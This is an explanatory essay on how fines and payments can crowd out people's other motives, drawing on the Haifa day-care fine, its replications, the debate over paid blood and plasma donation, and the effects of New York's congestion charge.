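The models in which an institution pays people assumed that payments don't change how much people value cooperating. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption in *Economic incentives and social preferences* (2011). If it doesn't hold, the total effect of an incentive is its direct effect on material costs and benefits plus its indirect effect on people's other motives.

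The token game's condition for contributing applies here too, except that v, now the value in shekels of punctuality for its own sake, depends on the fine f. The teachers noticed every late parent, so one who gains g by being late comes on time if

f + v(f) > g.

Introducing the fine changes the left-hand side by

f + (v(f) − v(0)).

The first term is the direct effect and the bracket is the indirect effect. Crowding out makes the bracket negative, but behaviour gets worse only if v falls by more than f.

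Suppose a parent gains 12 shekels by being late and values punctuality at 15. Any fine, however small, reduces that value to 1, and it doesn't recover:

| Fine | Value placed on punctuality | Fine plus value | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 15 | 15 | Comes on time |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | Comes late |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | Comes on time |
| Removed | 1 | 1 | Comes late |

The 10-shekel fine has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −14, so its total effect is −4. Doubling the fine makes the total effect +6. After the fine ends, even a parent who gains 2 shekels from lateness will be late, so lateness should rise again.

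Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this kind of crowding out categorical, because it depends on whether there is an incentive, not on its size. In marginal crowding out, motives weaken further as the incentive grows. If v fell by 1.2 for each shekel of the fine, raising the fine would do more and more harm until v reached zero at 12.5 shekels. Only a fine above 15 shekels would work better than no fine.

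Crowding out is harder to spot when the incentive still works. If the 10-shekel fine reduced v only from 15 to 9, its total effect would be +4, and a manager who saw lateness fall would have no reason to suspect it could have fallen further. In the 50 experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed, incentives often affected people's other motives, but this didn't always make the incentives counterproductive.

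In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The firemen's sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the following year. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes attribute the increase to anger and a weakened ethic of service. But a selfish fireman may simply have learned how many days he could take without getting into trouble, much as the parents learned that being late cost 10 shekels.

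*Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect* (Bruers, 2024) describes 13 models in which crowding out is rational, in the sense that people maximise their expected utility. Their utility can include motives other than money, so they need not be payoff maximisers.

### How much ten centres can show

Although the study covered only ten centres, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Average lateness rose more in every one of the six fined centres than in any of the other four. There are 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten, so if the fine had made no difference, choosing the fined centres at random would have produced this pattern only once in 210 times. An analysis that treats each centre as a single observation estimates that the fine added about 9 late arrivals a week per centre, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12.

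That is good evidence about these centres, which were all private, in the same part of Haifa and subject to the same fine, but we can infer little from it about a fine of 50 shekels or a place where parents are hardly ever late.

The finding also depends on accurate records. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' counts and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. The original researchers then reran the experiment with some changes he had suggested, and got the managers' consent for him to call them.

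In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again studied ten centres, this time over 18 weeks, and introduced a 10-shekel fine at six of them. Lateness rose at those six when the fine began and did not change significantly at the other four. It rose further at the six centres after the fine ended, an increase that had been too small to distinguish from chance in the first experiment. Both the informational and the norm-based accounts are consistent with this further rise, because lateness was free again and parents still had no reason to avoid it.

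The second experiment also recorded each family separately. Families that had often been late before the fine increased their lateness most. The norm-based account has slight difficulty explaining this, since these families presumably felt the least obligation to be punctual, which left less for the fine to weaken. But they may also have had jobs or journeys that gave them more reasons to be late.

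Other researchers failed to reproduce the effect in online surveys. They described the day-care situation to participants, introduced one of two fines or an appeal to social norms, and asked how they would behave. A second survey did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities. Fines reduced non-compliance in both surveys, with very little sign of crowding out. When the fines ended, the answers returned to their initial levels.

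These surveys cast doubt on how general the effect is, but they are a weak test of what happened in Haifa. Most people expect fines to deter, so respondents may predict that a fine would deter them. A survey also captures a first reaction, while the parents in Haifa were late slightly less often in the first week and took about a month to change their habits.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants real money in advance for real work. Participants who then broke the contract kept the money but left their partner with extra work. Neither a low fine nor one proportional to the extra work changed average performance, but fines made prosocial participants less likely to do the work and selfish participants more likely. The same fine could therefore help or harm a group, depending on how many of its members are selfish.

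Laboratory experiments also suggest that the damage can last. In eight experiments, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, 2024) found that incentives could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives had ended.

### A fine that worked

In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late arrivals fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

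The town charged for every quarter of an hour that a parent was late, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest. Two parents who had two children and worked full-time on the minimum wage paid €12 for an hour's delay, more than either earned in an hour. A single delay of up to 15 minutes was free, but the town charged for it afterwards if the family was late again. It could also exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late, though it had not yet done so.

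Parents, staff and councillors had spent a year working out the scheme. The letter to families mentioned the cost to the town but emphasised the disruption to the staff's personal and family lives. The town received only one letter and one email of protest.

The evidence is weaker than in Haifa because there was no comparison group and only 11 centres had usable records for 2012. In those centres, late arrivals between January and May fell from 271 to 157. They fell in seven centres, stayed the same in one and rose in three. Staff had less reason to record lateness before the town charged for it, so the true fall may have been larger.

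Parents also seem to have responded to the price. The share of delays longer than 15 minutes fell from 51% to 40%, perhaps because some parents hurried to avoid a second charge. But the average delay fell only from 14 minutes to 13.

Before the fine, parents in Asnières were late for about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin suggest that the norm of punctuality may be stronger in some cultures than in others. A badly designed fine can do more damage where the norm is strong, so the fall in lateness counts in favour of the scheme's design.

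### When people have more than one motive

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, argue that crowding out is unlikely when people act partly for themselves and partly for others. They assume that people enjoy showing others that they are generous. Paying someone to give to charity reduces this enjoyment, because observers can no longer tell whether the person did it for the money. But people get vaccinated partly to protect themselves, so vaccination isn't clear proof of generosity even without a payment, and paying for it takes away little of that enjoyment. Their experiments supported this prediction.

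Parents also arrive on time for mixed reasons, since they may be considerate or may just want to get home. If Kornhauser and colleagues are right, a loss of reputation for kindness probably did not make the Haifa parents late.

Payments can still weaken motives in other ways. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19 without a payment but declined when asked to consider one. Mentioning money also lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by 9 percentage points. People may reason that nobody would pay them to take something harmless, much as a selfish parent draws conclusions from a fine. The effect may be smaller in the general population, since these participants were already hesitant.

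### Size, escalation, message and source

A large enough fine should outweigh any loss of other motives, as the 20-shekel example shows, but there is little evidence on how large the fine must be. Gneezy and Rustichini observed that many American day-care centres charge large late fees and seem to have few late parents, but did not collect data on this. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, making the fine proportional to the harm worked no better on average than a low fine.

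The case for following Stigler's advice that penalties should grow with the offence is stronger. In Haifa, a parent who was already 10 minutes late had no financial reason to hurry. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) found a similar problem in an online experiment where participants could take money from one another. With a fixed penalty, people took money less often, but those who still took some took more, even after Teixeira allowed for the cost of the penalty. Asnières avoided this by charging for each quarter of an hour. It also threatened exclusion, so the fine did not show parents the worst that could happen if they kept arriving late.

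The timing of a penalty can matter too. The total that Teixeira's participants took fell significantly when they had to pay the penalty before taking money, but not when they paid the same amount afterwards.

Asnières explained the fine as protection for staff and involved parents in its design, which may have helped. But the town introduced these measures together with the higher charges and the threat of exclusion, so Deschamps and Pénin could not separate their effects. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes offer some indirect support from public goods games, where fines can strengthen cooperative motives if fellow players pay to impose them. Such fines show that other group members care about the norm, whereas a fine from an owner who keeps the money may look like a way to raise revenue.

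Kornhauser and colleagues tested whether it matters who receives the fine. Prosocial participants became more likely to honour their contracts when the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner they had let down, apparently because they could no longer think of it as payment for the partner's trouble. Compensating the injured party can therefore weaken deterrence. Giving the Haifa fines to the teachers would have been fairer to them, but might have made parents feel even more entitled to be late. That would matter less if the aim were to charge people for the costs they impose and let them decide, as with a road toll.

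## Paying for blood and plasma

The argument that payment weakens goodwill is older than the Haifa experiment. Richard Titmuss, a British social policy researcher, applied it to blood donation in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where some people sold their blood. He argued that paying for blood reduces the supply and makes the blood less safe. Ockenfels and Roth, in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, note that these ideas spread into policy guidelines worldwide despite mounting evidence against them.

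### Titmuss's two claims

Titmuss argued that paying for blood crowds out voluntary giving. He thought a sale means less to the donor than a gift, so the blood service loses more givers than it gains sellers. Suppose 1,000 people give blood for free and a payment of $30 puts off 300 of them. The service must attract 300 sellers to collect as much blood as before, and paying all 1,000 donors costs it $30,000 for blood it used to get free.

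Paying donors could make blood less safe even without changing anyone's motives. Blood services in 1970 had few tests for infections, so they relied on donors to say whether they had been ill. Without payment, selfish people stay at home, and the generous people who donate have little reason to lie because they don't want to infect a patient. But a seller who gets $30 for an hour they value at $10 loses $20 by admitting to hepatitis. Payment also attracts riskier donors if people who urgently need money are more likely to carry an infection.

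Paid donors can game the system by lying on the screening questionnaire, because the blood service sees only a bag of blood and their answers. A higher payment increases the gain from lying. The effect of payment on safety is also separate from its effect on supply, so payment could bring in more blood and still make it more dangerous.

### The Red Cross experiment

Lacetera, Macis and Slonim tested the claim about supply in *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), a field experiment with the American Red Cross and nearly 100,000 people. They offered some people a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. The offers made people more likely to donate, and larger offers had a larger effect.

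However, some of the extra donations came from people who changed when they gave or moved from other blood drives to those that offered rewards. A payoff maximiser who had already decided to give blood would do the same. This resembles gaming because the donor collects the reward without adding to the blood supply, although it requires no deception.

Suppose two neighbouring drives normally collect 50 donations each. One offers every donor a $10 gift card and collects 65, including six from people who would have gone to the other drive, which collects 44. The next month neither drive offers anything, and together they collect 97 instead of 100, because three people had given early. The gift cards cost $650, but how much blood they bought depends on what the researcher counts:

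| Comparison | Apparent gain in donations | Cost of gift cards per extra donation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive with gift cards against its neighbour | 21 | $31 |
| Drive with gift cards against its usual total | 15 | $43 |
| Both drives against their usual total | 9 | $72 |
| Both drives, including the next month | 6 | $108 |

The first comparison is the worst of the four because it counts each displaced donor twice, as a gain at one drive and a loss at the other. It has this flaw even though it looks like an experiment with a control group.

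Studies can also underestimate the effect of rewards by leaving people out. When the Red Cross told some people about the rewards, others who had not received the message also became more likely to donate. Counting only the people who got the offer misses these donors. Even after allowing for all these effects, the researchers found that the rewards had increased donations.

Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, had found a similar pattern in records of nearly 14,000 Red Cross drives. More valuable rewards attracted more donations, but they also drew more donors away from neighbouring drives. A blood service can use this by offering rewards in a city that is short of blood, but it gains much less from offering them everywhere than results at a single drive suggest.

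### Coupons, food and bus passes

The form of the reward may matter as much as its value. *Hide The Blood Money*, a blog post, describes a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town. Many said they would stop giving if they received a small amount of cash, but a voucher of the same value did not have this effect. The question was hypothetical, however, and Macis argues in *When field studies diverge* that much of the older evidence for crowding out in blood donation has the same weakness.

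Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, tested very small rewards at the Belgian Red Cross-Flanders. Its donors normally get a thank-you coupon worth €1.50 for giving blood and two coupons for giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, which manufacturers use to make medicines. The researchers grouped 12 donation centres into four sets of three similar centres and randomly assigned each centre in a set to a different treatment. Four centres changed nothing, four described the existing coupons in their monthly newsletter for nine months, and four did the same and also gave a third coupon for plasma during six of those months.

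The newsletter alone increased plasma donations by 4.6%. The extra coupon increased them by a further 7.1% but reduced blood donations by 3.3%. The coupon therefore lowered total donations if a centre normally collected more than about 2.2 blood donations for each plasma donation. That may still be worthwhile if plasma is scarcer than blood.

The extra coupon also cost the centre more per additional donation than its €1.50 value suggests. For every 100 plasma donations that would have happened anyway, the centre hands out 107 extra coupons to get seven more donations, which comes to about €23 for each additional donation. A payoff maximiser would be unlikely to donate plasma for another €1.50, and answers to a survey by Bruers and colleagues suggested that donors wanted to return the favour or took the coupon as a sign that plasma was badly needed. The researchers registered the trial only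 after it had ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their analysis before seeing the data.

In Granada, Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, matched each attempt to give blood with a pledge to help children in developing countries. Across 344 blood drives and 21,888 participants, the pledges raised donation rates by about 5%, and pledges of food for a day or a week worked best. The pledges add to the value people place on giving, but donors get nothing for themselves, so this incentive would have no effect on a purely selfish donor.

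China's "honour model" falls between paying donors and relying on unpaid donation. Frequent donors receive an honour card that gives them privileges such as free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared three provinces that introduced the model with 27 that did not in *Impact of shifting blood donation policy from gift to honour model*. They estimate that the model increased donations by 3.55% by the end of the second year and by 7.70% (95% confidence interval 2.42% to 12.98%) by the end of the fifth.

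The five-year estimate rests on Zhejiang alone. According to the BMJ Group, Zhejiang began the scheme in 2014, Jiangsu in 2017 and Hebei in 2018, when the data end. In 2018 China also stopped most hospitals from asking patients' relatives and friends to give blood, a practice that had supplied 35.6% of donations in some provinces by 2016, according to *Institutional Decoupling in China's Blood Donation Reform*. If the provinces without the scheme had relied more on this practice, the ban could account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues' robustness checks supported their result, but the two-year figure is safer to use.

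### Paid plasma centres

Cash payment is common for plasma. Jaworski (2025) reports in *The blood feud* that paid donors supply nearly 90% of the plasma used for medicines, and that the United States alone supplies 67%. The five countries that collect enough for their own patients (the United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and Czechia) all allow payment. A Canadian expert panel found that collecting large volumes of plasma from volunteers costs two to four times as much as buying it from paid donors.

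This comparison of countries doesn't isolate the effect of payment, since all five also allow commercial companies to collect plasma. They also differ in how often people may donate. American donors may give twice in seven days, four times as often as Czech donors, who may give every two weeks. Some of the American surplus therefore comes from letting the same people give more often.

Opponents fear that paid plasma will draw people away from unpaid blood donation. In *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.*, English and Jaworski measured how blood donations changed after Canada's three paid plasma centres opened. The Saskatoon centre gave donors a $25 gift card. They found a small increase in blood donations in Canada, and another when they repeated the analysis for American cities. *Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?*, a summary from Georgetown University,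 reports the increase as 80 to 100 blood donations per 1,000 plasma donations, with effects that varied between cities. With only three Canadian centres, other local changes could easily produce a difference of that size, so the study is better evidence against a large fall than for a real increase.

The Belgian experiment did find a fall, but the same donors could choose between blood and plasma at the same centre. A commercial plasma centre may attract different people. Jaworski cites German officials who say plasma donors are younger than blood donors, and a study in the Czech city of Brno, where donors at first switched from the public blood service to the company that paid for plasma. By 2012, more were switching the other way. As donors got older and found steady jobs, they came to prefer the tax benefits offered by the nominally unpaid public service.

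Researchers on both sides have ties to interested organisations. Jaworski discloses consulting fees from CSL Behring, which makes plasma medicines, and travel support from Grifols, which collects plasma and makes medicines from it, though *The blood feud* had no funding. According to the European Blood Alliance, the Belgian Red Cross-Flanders, which relies on voluntary donors, commissioned Bruers's research project on monetary incentives for blood donation. The Canadian study, unlike the Belgian one, did not randomise its centres, and its result suits the industry, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

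Canada has changed its policy on paying plasma donors. Canadian Blood Services, the country's main blood authority, has a page titled "Canadian Blood Services does not, and will not, pay donors". But in September 2022 it signed a 15-year agreement with Grifols (Demeter, 2022, *Paying for plasma is the new normal*). Grifols now collects plasma as the authority's agent and pays the donors.

### When a small payment makes things worse

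The best evidence for Titmuss's first claim comes from outside medicine. Gneezy and Rustichini, who ran the day-care study, also found that students collecting money for charity raised less when they received a small share of it than when they received nothing. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), Asulin, Heller and Munichor repeated the experiment with 245 pairs of high-school students. Some pairs got 1% of what they collected, some got 10%, and some got nothing. Others got no money, but the researchers stressed the task's importance and promised them public recognition.

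Pairs on 1% again collected less than unpaid pairs. The researchers had told the students that the payment would not come out of the charity's money, so a reluctance to take from the charity can't easily explain this. Pairs who were promised recognition collected the most, although the experiment can't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of stressing the task's importance. A payoff maximiser would collect nothing without pay, so a 1% payment could not make it collect less. But a pair that collects $100 earns only $1 at that rate, so even a slight loss of enthusiasm outweighs the payment.

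A change to Swedish can deposits let researchers study many reward levels instead of two or three. When Sweden withdrew its half-krona coin, manufacturers gradually replaced cans carrying a 0.5-krona deposit with cans carrying a 1-krona deposit. Over 42 months, the refund for an average monthly trip to the recycling machine rose from 9 to 18 kronor (about $1.25 to $2.50), at different speeds in different stores. *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour* reports that across 485 stores, recycling increased, then decreased, then increased again as the refund rose. The decrease was equivalent to 89 million cans a year across Sweden.

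An S-shaped response like this could explain why studies disagree. An experiment that compares two rewards may find an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on where the rewards fall on the curve. But more than 99% of Swedish adults already recycled cans, so a reward could attract few new recyclers but discourage many existing ones. Most people never give blood, so a reward for donating has far more room to attract new donors.

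Titmuss was wrong about supply for the kinds of reward that blood services usually offer. Gift cards, lottery tickets, coupons and privileges have all increased donations, though often by only a few per cent. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer found that lottery tickets worked especially well on less motivated donors. None of these experiments offered cash for whole blood, which Titmuss objected to and the Italian donors said they would refuse, so his claim about supply remains largely untested for cash payments.

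### Testing, and paying people to turn up

Testing weakens Titmuss's second claim without removing the incentive behind it. Suppose 1% of unpaid donors and 4% of paid donors carry a virus, and a test catches 99.9% of infected donations. The test cuts the number of infected donations that reach patients from 1,000 to 1 in every 100,000 unpaid donations, and from 4,000 to 4 in every 100,000 paid ones. Paid blood is still four times as risky, but both risks are very small. The Canadian Health Coalition, which campaigns against payment, can therefore be right that paid donors have higher rates of infection, and Jaworski can also be right that the medicines are safe.

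A seller's incentive to lie depends on when the service pays. If it pays only after a clean test, an infected seller who lies gives up an hour for almost no chance of payment. If it pays on the day of the donation, the seller still gains from lying once, though the service can turn them away afterwards.

Manufacturers can treat plasma with heat, solvents, detergents and very fine filters to remove or inactivate viruses. In 2002 the European medicines regulator found no evidence that paying donors made properly screened and treated plasma medicines riskier. Blood for transfusion doesn't always get such treatment, so the case for unpaid donation is stronger for blood, as Jaworski accepts.

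Canada's blood scandal led to the advice against paying donors, but it is weak evidence about payment. Demeter reports that contaminated blood and blood products in the 1970s and 1980s infected more than 30,000 Canadians with hepatitis C and 2,000 with HIV, and that more than 8,000 died. Payment can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian Red Cross relied on unpaid donors and the public inquiry found that the authorities had failed to screen donors and test donations properly. *Blood Donation Fear, Perceived Rewards, Self-Efficacy, and Intention to Return* reports, however, that paid donation in China caused severe public health problems before a 1998 law began to phase it out.

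A blood service can also remove the reason to lie by rewarding people for turning up, whether or not they are fit to give. American blood drives typically do this, according to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*. An ill person who tells the truth then still gets the reward, such as a T-shirt. People who know they can't donate may come just for the reward and waste the nurses' time, but Lacetera and colleagues found no increase in the share of ineligible donors at drives with rewards.

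The type of reward can affect who comes to donate. Goette and Stutzer found that a free cholesterol test brought no clear increase in usable blood and, if anything, slightly more blood that had to be thrown away. China's honour model did not change the share of donors who passed screening. That is reassuring, but donors who hide an illness can also pass, so laboratory results would be a better check. Modest rewards seem safe where services test donations properly, but Titmuss's warning still applies elsewhere.

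### After the payment stops

In Haifa, parents kept coming late after the fine ended. If payment did similar lasting damage to blood donation, a temporary reward could leave a blood service worse off than before.

Donations in the Red Cross experiment dipped immediately after the offers ended. This may be because some people gave early to collect a gift card and then couldn't give again for eight weeks, the minimum wait between whole blood donations in America. Such a dip would end once they became eligible again, whereas lost motivation would keep donations down. *Rewarding Volunteers* reports no long-term effects. However, people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none, which is the clearest hint of crowding out in the experiment.

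Some rewards may build a habit. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, studied a law that gives donors paid leave from work. They found that people who lost their right to the leave continued to donate more often. In Granada, people who had donated when there was a pledge responded more strongly to later pledges. The results from China don't cover what happens when rewards end, because the three provinces kept theirs.

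The broadest test, *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (2025), combines experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources, such as farmers, made 44,540 decisions in conservation games. Payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people on average conserved no less than if they had never been paid. However, each participant made only about 15 decisions, so the results after payment come from later rounds of a game rather than years of managing a forest. The paper warns that the experiments may not represent behaviour outside them. Lasting damage from payment looks uncommon in this evidence, but few studies have followed people for long after a real payment ended.

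### Objections that do not depend on supply

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose payment on moral grounds. Titmuss was mainly concerned that a market destroys the solidarity that giving blood to strangers expresses and strengthens, even if the market collects more blood. Jaworski replies that if scientists invented a perfect substitute for blood, nobody would keep collecting blood to promote altruism. This shows that patients' needs come first, but solidarity could still be a reason to prefer one of two systems that both meet those needs.

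Another objection is that payment turns part of the human body into merchandise. Plasma companies answer that they pay donors for their time and trouble, not for their plasma. If so, they should also pay people they reject after screening, which would give prospective donors less reason to hide an illness.

The hardest objection to answer is that payment exploits poor people. Ochoa, Shaefer and Grogan-Kaylor, in *The Interlinkage between Blood Plasma Donation and Poverty*, report that American centres received 53.5 million paid plasma donations in 2019, and that the number of centres grew from fewer than 300 in 2005 to over 900 in 2020. Someone who needs rent money may discount a health risk that appears only later. Jaworski cites research in which an important group of antibodies fell below a standard level in 26% of people who gave plasma weekly. American rules allow people to give twice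 a week. Monitoring donors' health would help, but donors who need the money have a reason to hide symptoms.

Payment can also be unfair because it is too low. Plasma sells for about $200 a litre, of which donors receive 20% to 30%. Ockenfels and Roth point out that societies usually protect workers from exploitation with minimum wages, not maximum ones, and a ban on payment cuts the donor's share to zero. A ban also does nothing about the poverty that made the offer attractive.

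The public may be less opposed to payment than policymakers are. *Moral Nimby-ism?* reports a survey of 826 Canadians in which over 70% said they would support paying plasma donors. Moral concerns were the main reason opponents gave. Countries that ban payment tend to rely on plasma from paid donors abroad. Italy doesn't let companies pay Italians for plasma, yet 38% of its plasma medicines come from paid donors in other countries. If it is wrong to pay a poor person for plasma, it is hard to defend buying the medicine from a company that has done so.

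## New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, New York has charged most drivers $9 a day to bring a car into the busiest part of Manhattan. The charge was designed to work as a price, unlike the Haifa day-care fine, which became one by accident. Drivers who pay the charge and feel no guilt are therefore behaving as the designers intended.

### Pigou's idea and the ideal toll

In the early 20th century, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for their externalities, the costs their actions impose on others. A selfish person who faces such a charge acts only if the benefit exceeds the full cost to everybody, so selfish choices become efficient. William Vickrey later applied the idea to roads.

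Drivers pollute the air and delay one another. When a lane is full, the Cato Institute (2025) explains, each extra vehicle slows the others slightly. Suppose V cars use a road each hour, each trip takes t(V) minutes, and drivers value a minute at w. The total cost of their time is w × V × t(V), and one more car raises it by

w × t(V) + w × V × t′(V),

where t′(V) is the delay that the extra car causes each driver. The new driver bears the first term, as the time spent on their own trip. Everyone else bears the second, so the ideal toll is

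traffic volume × extra delay per driver × value of time.

Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road, plus a minute for every 50 cars an hour, and that drivers value their time at $30 an hour. With 1,000 cars an hour, the trip takes 30 minutes and costs each driver $15 in time. One more car delays each of the others by 1.2 seconds, which adds up to 20 minutes, or $10. Someone who values the trip at $18 will drive, gaining $3 and costing the others $10.

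A $10 toll would be too high, though, because the harm from each car shrinks as traffic thins. The right toll depends on how many drivers it deters. If the least keen of the 1,000 drivers values the trip at $15, and each keener driver values it at 3 cents more than the last, the ideal toll is $8:

| Per hour | No toll | $8 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 800 |
| Minutes per trip | 30 | 26 |
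| Delay cost of one more car | $10 | $8 |
| Drivers' total gain, after time and tolls | $15,000 | $9,600 |
| Toll revenue | $0 | $6,400 |
| Overall gain | $15,000 | $16,000 |

The toll makes society $1,000 an hour better off, but it makes drivers $5,400 an hour worse off until the revenue is spent on them. Those who still drive pay $8 to save four minutes, which they value at $2, so it's not surprising that they dislike even a well-designed toll.

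### The rules in New York

New York had planned to start charging $15 in June 2024, but Governor Kathy Hochul postponed the scheme a few weeks before the launch (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The charge began at $9 on 5 January 2025 and will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

The zone covers Manhattan from 60th Street south, except for the highways along its two shores. Peak hours run from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends.

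| Vehicle | Peak charge |
|---|---|
| Cars and small commercial vehicles | $9 a day |
| Motorcycles | $4.50 a day |
| Trucks and buses | $14.40 to $21.60 a day |
| Taxis | $0.75 a trip |
| Rideshare cars | $1.50 a trip |

The daily rates are 75% lower overnight. Roadside equipment reads E-ZPass electronic tags. If a vehicle has no tag, cameras photograph its number plate and the owner gets a bill by mail, which can be 50% higher than the E-ZPass rate. Drivers who have already paid a toll at certain tunnels and bridges get a partial credit towards the charge.

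The charge is only a rough version of Pigou's toll, because a commuter who parks at 9 a.m. pays as much as someone who drives around the zone all day. Some economists also think the taxi charge is too low, since a taxi trip probably causes about as much congestion as a trip in a private car. Tarduno, in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, estimated the best peak charges for zones proposed in three American cities. Even these would achieve only 30% to 40% of the gains from ideal tolls, because they charge very different drivers the same price and shift some traffic to roads or hours without a charge.

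The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, collects the money and is using it to finance $15 billion of projects. According to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), these include $3 billion for extending the Second Avenue Subway, $3 billion for signals and $2 billion for making stations accessible. In October 2026, work began on a $1.9 billion upgrade of subway signals and track, some of which date from the 1930s. *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade* (Knapp, 2026) describes the upgrade as the largest project of its kind in the MTA's history.

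### How much faster traffic became

The MTA counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%, and expected more than $550 million in net revenue. The traffic figures compare vehicle numbers before and after the toll began, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated the toll's effect on traffic speeds. Using speeds from Google Maps, they compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. They used data from before the toll to work out how New York's speeds tended to move with speeds in the other five cities. They then used those cities' speeds after the toll began in January to predict New York's speeds without a toll, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted speeds as the toll's effect.

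Average weekday peak-hour speeds in the zone rose 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. But traffic also sped up in the other cities that winter, so Cook and colleagues attributed only a 15% increase to the toll. That estimate, from the first version of their paper, used less than two months of data from after the launch. It fell to about 10% when they extended the data to June 2025, and the revised paper, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, reports 11%. The effect may have faded after the first weeks, or those weeks may have been unusual.

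Speeds rose by 8% on local roads, 10% on main roads and 13% on the few stretches of highway in the zone. The original figure of 15% for the average increase is higher than all three because drivers also moved from slower roads to faster ones.

The before-and-after comparison overstated the toll's effect in early 2025, but may have understated it over the full year. The MTA reported that weekday speeds in the zone were only 4% higher than in 2024. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* points out that congestion has been getting worse in most American metropolitan areas. If traffic in New York would also have slowed down without the toll, the 4% rise understates the toll's effect. The two estimates also cover different months and may measure speed differently, so the national trend probably isn't the only reason they disagree.

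The MTA's announcement also listed record Broadway ticket sales, strong office leasing and a 3.4% rise in foot traffic in the zone. Cook and colleagues found that the toll had little effect on foot traffic or on spending in shops and restaurants. This is evidence against crediting the toll with the boom, and against the fear among some shopkeepers that it would keep customers away.

Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that ambulances reached emergencies sooner after the toll began. But the fire department had also started requiring crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which could free ambulances sooner. To isolate the toll's effect, the researchers compared places on either side of the zone's boundary, since the new rule applied on both.

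### Why most of the gain went to drivers who paid nothing

Before the launch, most economists in a survey were unsure whether drivers avoiding the zone would make traffic worse just outside it. Cook and colleagues found that traffic there generally got faster. Drivers who no longer go to Manhattan also stop using the roads that lead there. In the first version of their paper, speeds rose by 16% on outside roads where at least 80% of the traffic was heading for the zone, and by 4% on roads where less than 20% was.

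Small reductions in traffic can raise speeds substantially. Engineers describe each road by a congestion function, a curve that relates the speed of traffic to the number of cars on the road. Speed hardly changes while the road is fairly empty, then drops steeply once the number of cars passes a threshold. Traffic fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because it had been on a steeper part of its curve.

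In *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues split the daily effects on private cars between trips that pay the toll and trips that don't, valuing time at $40 an hour:

| | Trips that pay | Trips that do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Average time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
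| Average toll | $7.90 | $0 |
| Drivers' total gain or loss | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

The average driver who pays loses about $6 a trip, much like those in the $8 example. But drivers make 100 times as many trips without paying, so drivers as a whole gain even before the MTA spends any of the revenue. In another version of the paper, Cook and colleagues estimate the overall gain at $14.3 million a week or more. Drivers going into the zone gain only if they value their time at more than $153 an hour, while the threshold for drivers as a group is $21.

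This conclusion assumes that saving 12 seconds is worth 13 cents to a driver who probably didn't notice. Economists usually value time savings in proportion to their length, but a few seconds may be worth nothing to a driver who would spend them waiting at the next light. Such small savings are also hard to measure. In the first version, the increase in speed on trips entirely outside the zone was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. If the true gain on untolled trips were half the later estimate, drivers would roughly break even, and the case for the toll would depend on the benefits of spending the revenue.

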